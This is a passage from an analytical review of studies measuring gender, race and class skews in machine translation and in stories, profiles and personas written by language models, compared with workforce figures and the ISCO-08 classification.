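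The percentages are hard to interpret. For one metric, UvA-MT, the average difference between the two versions is 104% of the metric's range. An average difference can't exceed the range of individual scores, so the range must be based on something narrower, such as averages. UvA-MT, which has scores only for English sources, probably also explains why the differences look larger with English sources than with Turkish or Finnish ones. With Finnish sources, the other nine metrics average about 17% for Icelandic. Adding a tenth metric at 104% would raise that average to about 25%, close to the 26% reported for English sources.

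### The Icelandic objection

A test of this kind needs a feminine version that is as natural as the masculine one. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, object that Icelandic rarely has one. Of 394 Icelandic occupation terms in an earlier study, 381 were masculine, and speakers generally use them for women too. There is no feminine word for "professor", so GAMBIT+ puts "Herra" (Mr) before the noun in one version and "Frú" (Mrs) in the other. Icelandic speakers today seldom use either title, and neither changes the noun's grammatical gender.

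Some of the terms are wrong. Ingimundarson and colleagues found an invented feminine word for "writer", and an invented word for "nuclear power plant operator" that is the same in both versions except for "(fem.)" after one of them. A metric should mark down such translations.

Filandrianos and colleagues did use a newer Claude model to check whether gender was the only difference between the versions. In a tenth of the set, 86.75% of the Icelandic pairs passed, the lowest rate of any language, against 98.4% for Portuguese. The researchers reviewed about 100 of the failed pairs and found most of them acceptable. But this check doesn't settle the objection, because two versions can differ only in gender and still contain a word that doesn't exist. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the Icelandic data are worse than the 86.75% pass rate suggests, though they give examples rather than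 a count.

The objection undermines the Icelandic results, including Icelandic's place among the three languages with the largest differences. It has little effect on the overall average, since leaving out Icelandic lowers the average difference with Finnish sources only from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also does not affect the GAMBIT results for Greek and French, because the systems under test chose those forms themselves.

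A milder version of the problem could affect other languages in GAMBIT+. Feminine words for plumbers or ships' engineers may exist but be rare, and a metric may give a lower score to any rare word. Developers who rely on the metric would still favor masculine translations, but both the rarity of the feminine words and an association between men and plumbing would contribute. Native speakers could help separate these causes by marking which feminine forms people use.

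### Basque and regional labour statistics

Basque has no grammatical gender, and its personal pronouns are gender-neutral. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, used 1,827 Basque sentences to test translation into Spanish and French. The researchers took the sentences from WinoMT, an English test set, translated them into Basque with GPT-4o, then corrected the translations and adapted them to local life. They tested 15 systems, one of which translates only into Spanish.

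For the comparison, Murillo and colleagues used July 2025 figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service, and matched its categories by hand to their own list of 78 occupations. The figures cover the region where Basque is spoken, often for a specific job. GAMBIT has broader coverage, and its use of ISCO-08 makes the comparison easier to repeat in another country. A researcher extending the Basque study to Finland would have to match the occupations again.

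Every system over-represented masculine forms. In Spanish, GPT-5's translations had the highest correlation with the Basque workforce figures, at 0.49, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet's at 0.19, while a small Llama model's had almost none, at 0.07. A high correlation means that a system's ranking of occupations by gender roughly matches the workforce's, but the system can still use too many masculine forms throughout.

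Housekeepers had the highest masculine GRAPE score, averaging 23.4 across the systems in Spanish. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque figures, so this score corresponds to about 85% masculine translations. Hairdressers are 86.2% women, so their much lower score of 5.9 corresponds to an even higher share of masculine translations, about 95%. Some of the scores must be slightly off. Cashiers have a score of 6.9, but an occupation with 86.8% women can't score above 6.6 even if every translation is masculine.

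Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently translated with mostly feminine forms. Most of the large feminine scores were false positives. For example, one system often translated *ertzain* (a Basque police officer) as *la Ertzaintza* (the police force), a feminine noun. The program that assigned gender relied mainly on the article, so it counted the police force as a female officer.

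### How much of the skew is grammar

In French, Greek and Spanish, a masculine noun can refer to a man or to a person whose gender is unknown. Linguists call the second use a *masculine generic*. A system that uses masculine nouns for 95% of workers in its translations is therefore not necessarily describing 95% of them as men. It may be following the same convention as a human translator.

People also use masculine forms when gender is unspecified. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) found that masculine generics were very common in human translations of European Parliament debates where the English left gender open. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) compared six language models with French speakers in answers to everyday questions. Masculine generics made up 54% to 59% of the models' nouns for people, and 61% and 65% in two sets of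 answers written by humans. Two human datasets are too few to show that the models use masculine generics less than people do, but there is no sign that they use them more. A human translator would also be unlikely to produce an even split between masculine and feminine forms.

This explanation makes the skew less surprising, but the skew can still do harm. Doyen and Todirascu cite experiments in which French and German readers tended to picture men when they read masculine plurals, even for jobs they associated with women. Readers may therefore picture a man even when a translation uses the masculine only as a default.

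Grammar also can't explain the differences between occupations. French has masculine and feminine forms for both secretaries and finance managers, yet Claude made 94% of the secretaries feminine and none of the finance managers. A purely grammatical default would have made both masculine, so the contrast between occupations within one system is better evidence of stereotyping than the overall masculine share. Midwives are weaker evidence because the usual French word, *sage-femme*, contains the word for "woman". The systems also differ from one another under the same grammatical rules, as the larger NLLB model's 93 balanced groups in Greek show.

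More recent work supports a masculine default that other information can override. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models tuned for translation from English into Italian, Spanish, French and German. When a sentence gave no clue to gender, 69% to 93% of the gendered translations were masculine. TowerPlus had the strongest default and was also the best at following clues, so better use of context doesn't remove the default. When the researchers changed "he" to "she" in the English, TowerPlus got both versions right for 64% to 87% of the sentence pairs.

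Manna and colleagues then switched off up to 20 attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, starting with those that attended most to the pronoun. The models became much worse at producing feminine forms where the sentence required them, while masculine forms hardly changed. The models seem to need a signal to write a feminine form and default to the masculine without one. The experiment can't show where this default comes from, because masculine generics and texts about men both add many masculine nouns to the training data.

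Translation into English largely avoids the confound of the generic masculine, since generic "he" is now old-fashioned. This makes Farkas and Németh's test of translation from Hungarian easier to interpret, although it covers only pronouns. For Greek and French, human translations of the GAMBIT texts would be the most useful addition, because researchers could then subtract the translators' share of masculine forms from the system's.

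### Translations that avoid gender

GAMBIT's skew scores leave out translations that keep the worker's gender unclear, because the researchers regard these as the desired result. In the March version, gender-unclear translations made up 2% to 7% of the Greek output and 11% to 19% of the French output, depending on the system.

Leaving out translations with no clear gender can hide an improvement. About 79% of Claude's French translations were masculine, 8% feminine and 13% unclear, so 91% of the gendered ones were masculine. If a new version used neutral terms for half of the translations that are now masculine, masculine forms would fall to about 40% of all translations. They would still be 83% of the gendered ones, and the GRAPE score would fall only from 0.82 to 0.66.

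A high share of translations with unclear gender doesn't prove that a system is designed to avoid gender assumptions. M2M100 left gender unclear in 34% of its French conversations but only 5% of its short statements, which suggests that the format of the text affected the result more than any attempt at neutrality.

Translators can deliberately avoid specifying gender, even in Greek. For "pensioners", a translator working with Savoldi and colleagues wrote the equivalent of "the retired individuals", which is grammatically neuter. The researchers gave five open-weight language models guidelines and examples for doing this. The models could recognise when a sentence called for a neutral translation, but they didn't consistently produce one. Scoring such translations automatically is also difficult because there are many ways to write them. When three professionals neutralised the same 200 Greek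 sentences, their wording was identical only about 15% of the time.

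## Experiments in which a model describes a worker in a given occupation

A model that writes a story has to invent the worker, whereas a translation system works from an existing text. Researchers name an occupation without specifying the worker's gender or race, ask the model for a story or profile many times, and count how often it supplies each gender or race. Most of these audits use English, where a name such as Maria is enough to show that an engineer is a woman, so masculine nouns that can refer to anyone create much less ambiguity than in Greek or French.

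Researchers use different prompts that leave the worker's gender to the model. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked for the opening of a story and the main character's full name. Van der Linden and colleagues asked for a profile with seven fields, including gender and ethnicity, so the model had to state both. Kazemi and colleagues asked for scripts for videos, podcasts and films, some in Hindi, Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba.

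Unless the profile has a field for gender, the researcher has to infer it from the text. Chen and colleagues used the character's name, which gave the right gender for 98.77% of the 3,000 stories they checked by hand. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) counted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", a method that is very accurate but leaves out up to a fifth of the texts, depending on the model. Gadhia and colleagues used a language model to classify gender from any available clue. Pronouns would have worked badly for them, because about 16% of the stories they checked were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

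| Audit | Models | Occupations | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ten from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 106 | US workforce, 2023, and stereotype ratings from 2003 |
| Mickel and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 63 | US workforce, 2024 |
| van der Linden and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral-medium | 41 | US workforce, 2023 |
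| Gadhia and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B at four stages of training | 15 | US workforce, 2025 |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.1 | 12, plus 10 household tasks | Survey of beliefs in four countries |

None of these audits covers the newest models. Providers have also retired some of the versions that van der Linden and colleagues tested, so nobody can repeat that audit exactly.

### One model at four stages of training

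Companies rarely publish the unfinished versions of their models, so most audits cannot tell at what point in training a skew arises. The Allen Institute for AI does publish them, along with the training data, for a family of models called OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues, whose study dates from October 2026, tested the seven-billion-parameter model at four successive stages:

- The base model has only learned to predict the next word in a very large collection of text.
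- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on about 2.1 million examples of a request and a suitable response.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, so that it favours the better one.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives it tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

The last three stages make up *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

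Gadhia and colleagues used ISCO-08 to help choose occupations. They started with 284 titles compiled in earlier studies of gender bias, but some of these, such as student, retiree and housewife, are not occupations. They used the classification's 43 sub-major groups to remove them, along with titles such as assassin and mobster. ISCO-08 excludes students and retirees, but a contract killer works for pay, so removing assassins was partly the researchers' own judgement. They then kept the 84 titles that appeared at least 500 times in the fine-tuning data, and chose 15 from across the range of female shares in the US workforce. They did not use ISCO-08 after that, and measured the skew against US figures.

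Each prompt named one of the 15 occupations, stated whether the person had attended university, and asked the model to fill in missing details such as name and gender. The researchers collected 20 stories for each combination of occupation, education, training stage and randomness setting, or 9,600 in total. They collected another 9,600 from prompts that stated the person's gender, and used these to check the gender classifier. The classifier matched the stated gender in 90.5% of these stories, found no gender in 4.0% and chose the wrong one in 5.5%. The study gives a single error rate for women and men together. If the classifier mistook men for women more often than the reverse, part of any surplus of women would be measurement error.

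Post-training made female characters more frequent. The table gives the odds ratio for a female character at each stage, relative to the base model. The last column converts that ratio into the percentage of characters who would be women in an occupation where the base model's figure is 50%.

| Stage | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Women, if the base model writes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
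| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

All three stages clearly differ from the base model, but the steady rise from one stage to the next is less certain because the three intervals overlap widely. Most of the change comes with fine-tuning, though some of it may be due to differences in the wording of the prompts. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a passage to continue, while the later versions received an instruction.

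The differences between occupations were far larger than the effect of training. Across all four stages, the odds that the model described a woman were more than a thousand times as high for secretaries as for carpenters. Tripling the odds raises a share of 1% to only about 3%, so an occupation whose workers are almost all men in the base model's descriptions remains mostly male after training. Compared with the US workforce, the model overrepresented women in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and post-training widened this gap.

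Nothing obvious in the fine-tuning data explains the shift. Words for women, such as "she" and "mother", are 7.7% more frequent there than words for men, a difference Gadhia and colleagues consider too small to explain it, and most mentions of the 15 occupations are associated with men. But these counts cover every kind of text. The test most closely resembles examples in which a writer invents a character, and a strong preference for women in those examples could easily be missed in a count of the whole collection.

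The skew for a single occupation also depends on how well its title matches a US category. "Carpenter" and "nurse" match well, but the researchers had to match "scientist" to a whole field of work and "teacher" to a group that includes university lecturers and librarians. They compared entrepreneurs with "Managers, all other", a category for managers not classified elsewhere.

The education setting also affects the result for doctors, because half of their profiles state that the person never attended university, which is true of hardly any real doctors. Across all occupations, the odds that the person was a woman were about twice as high for graduates as for non-graduates. If the same holds for doctors and half of the non-graduates are women, about two-thirds of the graduates are women. The average over graduates and non-graduates then probably understates how far the model over-represents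 women among doctors.

### More women, in much the same order

Chen and colleagues found a similar combination in older models. They had ten models each write 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Depending on the model, the share of men averaged 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the US workforce.

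The researchers then ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared this order with two others, one based on the US workforce and one on a 2003 study in which people rated how masculine or feminine each occupation seemed. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the workforce order. The difference was small for GPT-4o, which put about 78% of occupation pairs in the same order as the ratings and 77% in the same order as the workforce. The difference was largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose figures were roughly 73% and 67%.

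This is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems. The raters judged exact titles such as "writer" and "author", while the US figures combine the two. A model that distinguishes between them can match their order in the ratings, but not in the workforce figures, which give both the same value. More detailed workforce figures might narrow or remove the difference.

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the surplus of women, because GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before such training was common, made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and in the text it learned from. OLMo 3 is a better test because Gadhia and colleagues could follow one model through training. In nearly all of the 84 candidate occupations, its base version already wrote about a higher share of women than the US workforce has, so post-training can't be the only source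 of the surplus. Recent base models may have picked it up from text that chatbots wrote, but neither study tests this.

An average over occupations can also misrepresent what a model does in each one. Van der Linden and colleagues collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, or 1,000 from DeepSeek. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender and Gemini 89%. A user who asks DeepSeek, Mistral or GPT-4 for ten engineers will therefore usually get ten men or ten women.

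The gender a model gives most workers in an occupation usually matches the majority in the US workforce. The two differed in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and in 20 of those the occupation was mostly male in the workforce but mostly female in the profiles. In 2023, 23% of US chefs were women, compared with 59% to 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. Women made up 78% of the engineers in Gemini's profiles, compared with 15% in the workforce.

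When a few occupations flip like this, the overall skew depends heavily on how the researcher treats them. Van der Linden and colleagues prefer an analysis that gives less weight to unusual occupations. For an occupation in which 36% of real workers are women, that analysis puts Gemini's share of women about 8 points below the real share. Their ordinary regression, which weights occupations equally, puts it about 1 point above. The results for individual occupations are safer to rely on than a single figure for Gemini.

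### Race and ethnicity in the same profiles

The racial skews were larger. On average across the four models and 41 occupations, White workers were about 31 percentage points below their 2023 US share and Black workers were 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above.

These four gaps add up to −11 points instead of zero, partly because the US figures count White Hispanic workers as both White and Hispanic. That overlap probably explains much less of the shortfall in Black workers than of the shortfall in White workers, because most Hispanic workers who report a race are not Black. The profiles included almost no Black workers in many occupations, with exceptions such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's profiles.

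For some occupations, a model gave nearly every worker the same race. Gemini varied race the most of the four models, but it described 99.9% of its housekeepers as Hispanic. Mistral over-represented Asian workers among biologists by 87 percentage points. Overlap between categories can't produce gaps that large.

The four models come from American, Chinese and French companies but gave similar results, which van der Linden and colleagues take as a sign of shared causes, such as overlapping training text. However, all four received the same prompt, which specified the United States and required an ethnicity, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a shared sensitivity to its wording.

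### How often and how a model portrays a group

Counting how often each group appears in an occupation doesn't show whether the model describes the groups differently. For example, if a model writes about 50 female and 50 male engineers, the skew relative to an even split is zero, even if the women mentor schoolgirls and the men start companies.

Mickel and colleagues found that women's share of the workers described was above the US figure in most of the 63 occupations they audited. They then collected texts until they had at least 100 about each gender for each occupation and prompt, and looked for words that were significantly more common for one gender. In GPT-4o-mini's texts about engineers, the words for women included "empowered" and "young", and those for men included "startup" and "technical". Across occupations, words related to empathy, yoga, inspiration and diversity were more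 common for women, and words related to sports were more common for men.

The prompts behind these texts didn't mention gender. For comparison, Mickel and colleagues also asked the models to describe women and men explicitly. In every occupation and model they could test, the vocabulary for women in the unspecified case was closer to that for requested women than to that for requested men. Likewise, the vocabulary for men was closer to that for requested men. The resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o-mini also wrote about more women. A model that writes about women more often can therefore spread a stereotyped description of them more widely.

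The method excludes occupations with the most lopsided gender counts, such as those where almost none of the texts describe men, because it requires each gender to make up at least 10% of the texts about an occupation. Statistically significant differences in vocabulary can be small, and some of the words are complimentary. Mickel and colleagues argue that even praise can do harm, for example when stories about "inspirational" women attribute success to personal effort and ignore the obstacles.

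*Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025) made much fuller use of ISCO-08, with English prompts for all 436 unit groups and Italian prompts for 813 titles from Italy's national classification, which carries ISCO codes. Nine open models from the Aya, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families completed prompts such as "she is a motorcycle driver and she is". Each prompt states the worker's gender, so the experiment measures how the models describe workers but not how often they make the worker a woman.

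Two people labelled 4,500 of the completions. In English, 4% of the completions about women mentioned physical appearance, compared with 1% for men. Personal identity, which includes details of private life, came up in 23% of completions about women and 21% of those about men, a difference too small to mean much. Language about warmth and getting along with others was more common for women in almost all the models. Base models also tended to produce words such as "mother" for women, but after post-training these words were mostly no longer distinctive of completions about women.

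In Italian, 36.6% of the completions changed the gender in the prompt, usually to masculine, compared with 0.33% in English. The models never changed the gender of a masculine prompt. Masculine nouns that can refer to anyone may explain part of this, but the contrast also shows that an English audit reveals little about the same model in another language.

Casula and colleagues also used embeddings to compare the completions across ISCO-08's sub-major groups. Completions about the same group were clearly similar when the gender was the same (an effect size of about 0.55) and almost as similar when it differed (0.50). Gender made a clearer difference between related groups, whose completions were similar when the gender was the same but much less so when it differed. Even this difference may partly reflect words such as "she" and "he", because the researchers removed the prompt but not the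 pronouns that followed it. They conclude that gender largely shapes how models describe occupations, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

Post-training can also change how varied the descriptions are. When Gadhia and colleagues specified a gender, the base model wrote slightly more varied stories about women than about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After each stage of post-training, the stories about men were more varied, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The model also portrayed people with a degree more favourably than people without one, by 0.54 standard deviations on a measure of social regard. On the same measure, the base model portrayed women more favourably than men, by 0.20. An audit of gender alone would have missed the larger difference.

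Some descriptions showed a smaller pay gap between women and men than the US figures. Van der Linden and colleagues compared the salaries in the profiles for occupations where a model had produced both women and men. The median gap was zero for three of the models and $750 for Gemini, compared with $7,592 in favour of men in the US figures.

### Asking about a job and writing a script about it

Kazemi and colleagues, in their study from September 2026, compared what a model answers with what it writes. First they asked who typically does a job in a given country. Then they asked for a script about, for example, an Indian person working as a doctor, and recorded the main character's gender. The answers followed local beliefs well. For the five general-purpose models, the average correlation with the survey in each country was 0.81. The scripts contained more men than the answers implied, most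 of all in some of the local languages:

| Country and language | Men, in direct answers | Men, in scripts |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |

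The percentages are approximate, partly because a script with no clear gender counts as halfway between male and female. They cover all 22 roles, including household tasks such as caring for elderly relatives.

The shift towards men was statistically clear in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, but not in Hausa or in English prompts about India, Kenya or Nigeria. An audit in English alone would have missed most of this shift. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the scripts imitate film and television, where studies find about three male characters for every female one.

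Grammar is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Hindi marks gender on many verbs and adjectives, but Hausa also marks gender on many words and showed no clear shift. Swahili and Yoruba both showed a clear shift, though neither has separate words for "he" and "she".

However, that lack of gendered pronouns makes the results for Swahili and Yoruba harder to check. GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the characters, had to rely on names and other clues. The two people who checked its labels read English translations, and a translation system may have added a "he" that wasn't in the original. Both people named a specific gender for only 71 of the 160 scripts they read, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 69 of those. This is good evidence that it labels clear cases correctly, but weaker evidence about scripts in which gender is unclear. Speakers of each language could resolve this uncertainty by labelling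 the original scripts.

In the English scripts, the share of men is 51.3% for all four countries. Separate samples of this size would normally differ by at least a few tenths of a point, even if nationality had no effect on the models' output, so the table may repeat one pooled figure. The contrast with Hindi and Yoruba is large enough to hold despite such an error, but comparisons among the English rows are not reliable.

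The gap is most striking for cooks. The general-purpose models' answers implied that 16% of cooks were men, while their scripts implied 79%. But "cook" was confused with "police officer" in the Yoruba version of the prompt, so the size of this gap is doubtful unless the researchers removed the resulting scripts.

These results don't necessarily contradict the surplus of women in the other audits, because the experiments differ. Kazemi and colleagues compared scripts with the same model's answers, not with the workforce, and used different roles, settings and languages. The training text also matters. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was the only one of the eight whose scripts leaned more towards women than its answers did, though the difference was borderline. Its developers had trained it on conversations in which most participants were pregnant women and new mothers.

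When Kazemi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for balanced representation, the correlation between its scripts and local beliefs fell from 0.45 to −0.22. The negative correlation means the model tended to put women in roles local people associate with men, and men in roles they associate with women. Asking it to match the country's actual demographics avoided this reversal but brought no reliable improvement.

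### What ISCO-08 and national figures would change

Four of the five audits compare models with the US workforce, although people use the models all over the world. If researchers coded the same occupations to ISCO-08, they could compare a model's stories with the workforce of any country that publishes suitable figures. The stories would need to be set in that country, and preferably written in its language, so that researchers don't compare Indian workers, for example, with a model's stories about American ones.

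Classifying occupations by ISCO-08 would also show which kinds of work an audit leaves out. Nine of Gadhia and colleagues' 15 occupations, including artist and teacher, are normally in major group 2, professionals. None is in major group 5, service and sales workers, or major group 8, machine operators. The results may therefore not apply to shop assistants, care workers or bus drivers. A researcher could avoid this by choosing unit groups from every major group and weighting the results by the number of workers in each.

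With 100 stories per occupation, the estimated share of women has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and covering all 436 unit groups would take 43,600 stories for each model and language. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) covers 50 occupations and six models, but its baseline has only one gender-neutral text per occupation, model and language. That may be enough to compare English and Hindi overall, but it is far too few texts to estimate the share of women in any one occupation.

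Models can also misinterpret official titles. When Casula and colleagues used the ISCO-08 title for a mixed crop and animal producer, a model could interpret "producer" as a farm. The problem was worse in Italian, where feminine job titles often have the same endings as the names of machines. The models interpreted 12.3% of feminine Italian subjects as abstract entities, such as businesses, and 6.7% as objects. Researchers would do better to use an everyday title in the prompt and keep the ISCO-08 code in their records. Native speakers should check that each translated title still belongs to the same unit group, which would catch errors like the Yoruba cook.

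The greatest loss would be detail in the workforce figures. The US tables have a separate figure for chefs, but a two-digit ISCO-08 table puts them in group 34 with photographers, sports coaches and legal assistants. The researcher could no longer tell whether a model that describes most chefs as women overstates women's share of the occupation. Many countries also have no comparable figures on race.

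Some titles would remain vague. "Scientist" covers physicists, biologists and sociologists, who belong to different ISCO-08 groups, and "entrepreneur" has no group because owning a business isn't an occupation. A researcher can replace "scientist" with "chemist" (2113), but would have to replace "entrepreneur" with a specific job, such as running a restaurant.

A sensible compromise is to record both the US and ISCO-08 codes. Researchers can then compare stories set in the United States with detailed US figures, including those on race, and use ISCO-08 for a broader comparison in other countries. Kazemi and colleagues found no comparable figures on occupations for Kenya and Nigeria. The codes would still let researchers compare stories set there with those from elsewhere, but the reference would have to be a survey of beliefs or an even split.

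## Which occupations models choose, and how highly they rate them

A prompt that names an engineer can show which gender a model gives engineers, but not how often the model would choose that job itself. Some audits leave the job open and count the occupations the model chooses. The model can choose any occupation, so these audits need a classification that covers all work. They also measure skew in class and status, which can be large even when the model writes about equal numbers of women and men.

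### The jobs of invented people

Social scientists have begun using language models to simulate groups of people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested how realistic these simulations are by having eight models simulate group chats between invented participants. Three models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, o3 and the older InstructGPT), three from Meta's Llama family and two from DeepSeek.

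In half of the chats, the model generated the participants itself. The prompt named no country and called for one person at a time, whose identity and role should be "ordinary, common, diverse" and follow "real social distribution patterns". Llama 3.1 generated 5,300 people this way, and the other models generated 1,100 each.

Another language model, GLM-Z1-flash, then used the definitions of ISCO-08's ten major groups to assign each description to one of them. It did this three times for each person, and Bian and colleagues kept the majority answer. For the comparison, they used modelled estimates of the world's workforce in 2023 from the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025). They also counted how often ISCO-08's example occupations appear in Google's collection of digitised books.

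| ISCO-08 major group | World's workers, 2023 | People invented by the models | Occupation mentions in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals (2) | 10.4% | 26.6% (DeepSeek Reasoner) to 62.2% (Llama 4) | 52.2% |
| Managers (1) | 3.5% | Up to 13.5% (Llama 4) | 13.6% |
| Skilled agricultural workers (6) and elementary occupations (9) | 40.2% | 0.7% (DeepSeek Chat) to 6.4% (InstructGPT) | 1.7% |

About 76% of the people Llama 4 invented were professionals or managers, compared with 14% of the world's workers. Some over-represented jobs do not have high status. Clerical workers, for example, made up 15.4% of the people Llama 3.3 invented, compared with 4.9% of the world's workers.

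The combined figure for groups 6 and 9 doesn't show whether the models leave out group 6 (farmers), group 9 (cleaners and labourers), or both.

### How much coding errors could explain

Bian and colleagues checked 100 random roles by hand and agreed with the automatic code for 83 of them. Coding errors can badly distort the share of a small category, so errors at this rate might account for the missing farmers and labourers.

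They could not. InstructGPT had the highest measured share, 6.4%. Even if every disagreement hid an agricultural or elementary worker, that share would rise only to about 23%, far below 40.2%. A sample of 100 is small, and the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 26%, but this would still give only about 32%. (The check covers the models together, so the rate for any one of them could be higher.)

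The other results hold up less well under the same test. If all the disagreements were people wrongly coded as professionals, Llama 4's share of professionals would fall from 62.2% to about 45%, still more than four times the world figure, and DeepSeek Reasoner's would fall from 26.6% to 9.6%, slightly below the world figure. The surpluses of managers and clerical workers are smaller than 17 points, so coding errors could in principle account for all of each surplus. Errors that large and one-sided are unlikely, but managers are hard to code. For example, a chat reproduced by Bian and colleagues includes an assistant manager at a large shop, who could be coded as a retail manager in major group 1 or a shop supervisor in major group 5.

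Another person in that chat is a retired medical receptionist. The coding prompt had no option for people without a job, so the receptionist was probably coded as a clerical support worker, although the ILO figures include only people in work.

### The world's workforce or a rich country's

Because the prompt asked for real social patterns, it is fairer to compare the models' choices with a real workforce than with an even split between major groups. The world's workforce may not be the right one, though. Farming employs a far larger share of workers in poor countries than in rich ones, and a prompt in English may lead a model to write about people in a rich country. All five people in the reproduced chat live in the United States.

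If the right comparison is a rich country where 25% of workers are professionals and 12% are agricultural or elementary workers (groups 6 and 9), DeepSeek Reasoner's 26.6% for professionals is nearly right, but Llama 4's 62.2% is still 37 points too high. The shortfall in agricultural and elementary workers would shrink from 34–40 points to 6–11. Coding error could then explain the whole shortfall, since the 17 points from the coding check is larger.

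These percentages are invented, but the ILO's modelled series includes separate estimates for high-income countries, which would have been a useful second reference. Figures for single countries also help. In Japan, professionals and technicians together made up 19.1% of workers in 2023, according to JILPT's *Occupational composition of employment* (2025). All eight models put a larger share of their people in the professional group alone. Japan's figures fit ISCO-08 only loosely, and some rich countries have a larger share of professionals, but Llama 4's people would not be representative of any country that could plausibly be chosen for comparison.

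If the user wanted people from around the world, placing them all in America would itself be a skew. A researcher could separate the effect of the model's choice of country from that of its choice of occupation by recording where each invented person lives and comparing the jobs given to people in each country with that country's workforce. Any gap that remained would be due to the choice of occupation, and the rest of the gap with the world's workforce would be due to the choice of country.

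The form of the request may also matter, because asking 1,100 times for one ordinary person is different from asking for 1,100 people who together resemble the population. A model that could describe the world's workforce accurately could still write about a teacher nearly every time, because a teacher is a typical answer to the first request. Researchers could test this by asking the model directly what share of the world's workers are in each major group. Kazemi and colleagues found large differences between what models answered about gender and what they wrote in scripts, and the same could be true of occupations.

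### Books as a possible cause

Professionals make up 52.2% of the occupation mentions in books, while groups 6 and 9 make up only 1.7%. Bian and colleagues conclude that models inherit the skew from their training text, where people write more about lawyers and professors than about farm labourers. This is plausible, since many models learn partly from books and the models' choices skew the same way.

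Counting job titles in Google's book collection doesn't prove what causes the models' biases, and the researchers partly acknowledge this by calling their evidence on causes correlational. The books stand in for training data that also contain websites, forums and code. The count also depends on the list of search terms. ISCO-08 has 92 unit groups for professionals and 51 for groups 6 and 9 combined, so a search based on its examples probably starts with more professional titles. Some titles are ordinary words with other uses, such as "judge", and others are phrases that few writers would use, such as "mixed crop grower".

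The share of professionals varies from 26.6% to 62.2% between models, which is another reason for caution. If the text alone determined the result, models that learned from similar text should produce similar shares. Later training, model size and how each model responds to the prompt could all contribute to the differences.

OLMo 3 would allow a better test. Researchers could count the occupations in its own training text. They could then prompt the version from each stage of training to invent people, and see when the surplus of professionals appears.

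A comparison with human writers would also help. Bian and colleagues took the participants for the other half of their chats from PersonaChat, a collection of short character descriptions written by paid online workers, but left these characters' occupations out of their comparison. If people who invent characters also favour teachers and nurses over farm labourers, the models may be imitating the way people write stories.

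### A skew of class can survive a balance of gender

In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), GPT-4o invented ten people, five women and five men in alternation. All ten had white-collar jobs in technology, business or management, such as software engineer, product manager, data analyst and chief executive. None was a nurse, shop assistant, driver or cleaner. Ten people are too few for a reliable percentage, but an audit that counted only women and men would have found no skew and missed the narrow range of jobs.

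The same can happen when developers correct a model for gender bias. If they raise the share of women among its engineers and executives, the gender figures improve, but the model still leaves out cleaners. Leaving out jobs may even improve some of the gender figures, for instance if the model seldom writes about occupations in which it would make nearly everyone a man.

Models can also react to a user's class. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, gave three small open models 2,000 questions about work in 20 professions. After each question they added a remark about the user, such as their gender, race or income. They then measured how hard the answer was to read, using the length of its words and sentences and its share of uncommon words. Mentioning a high or low income changed the reading level, but mentioning gender or race made little difference.

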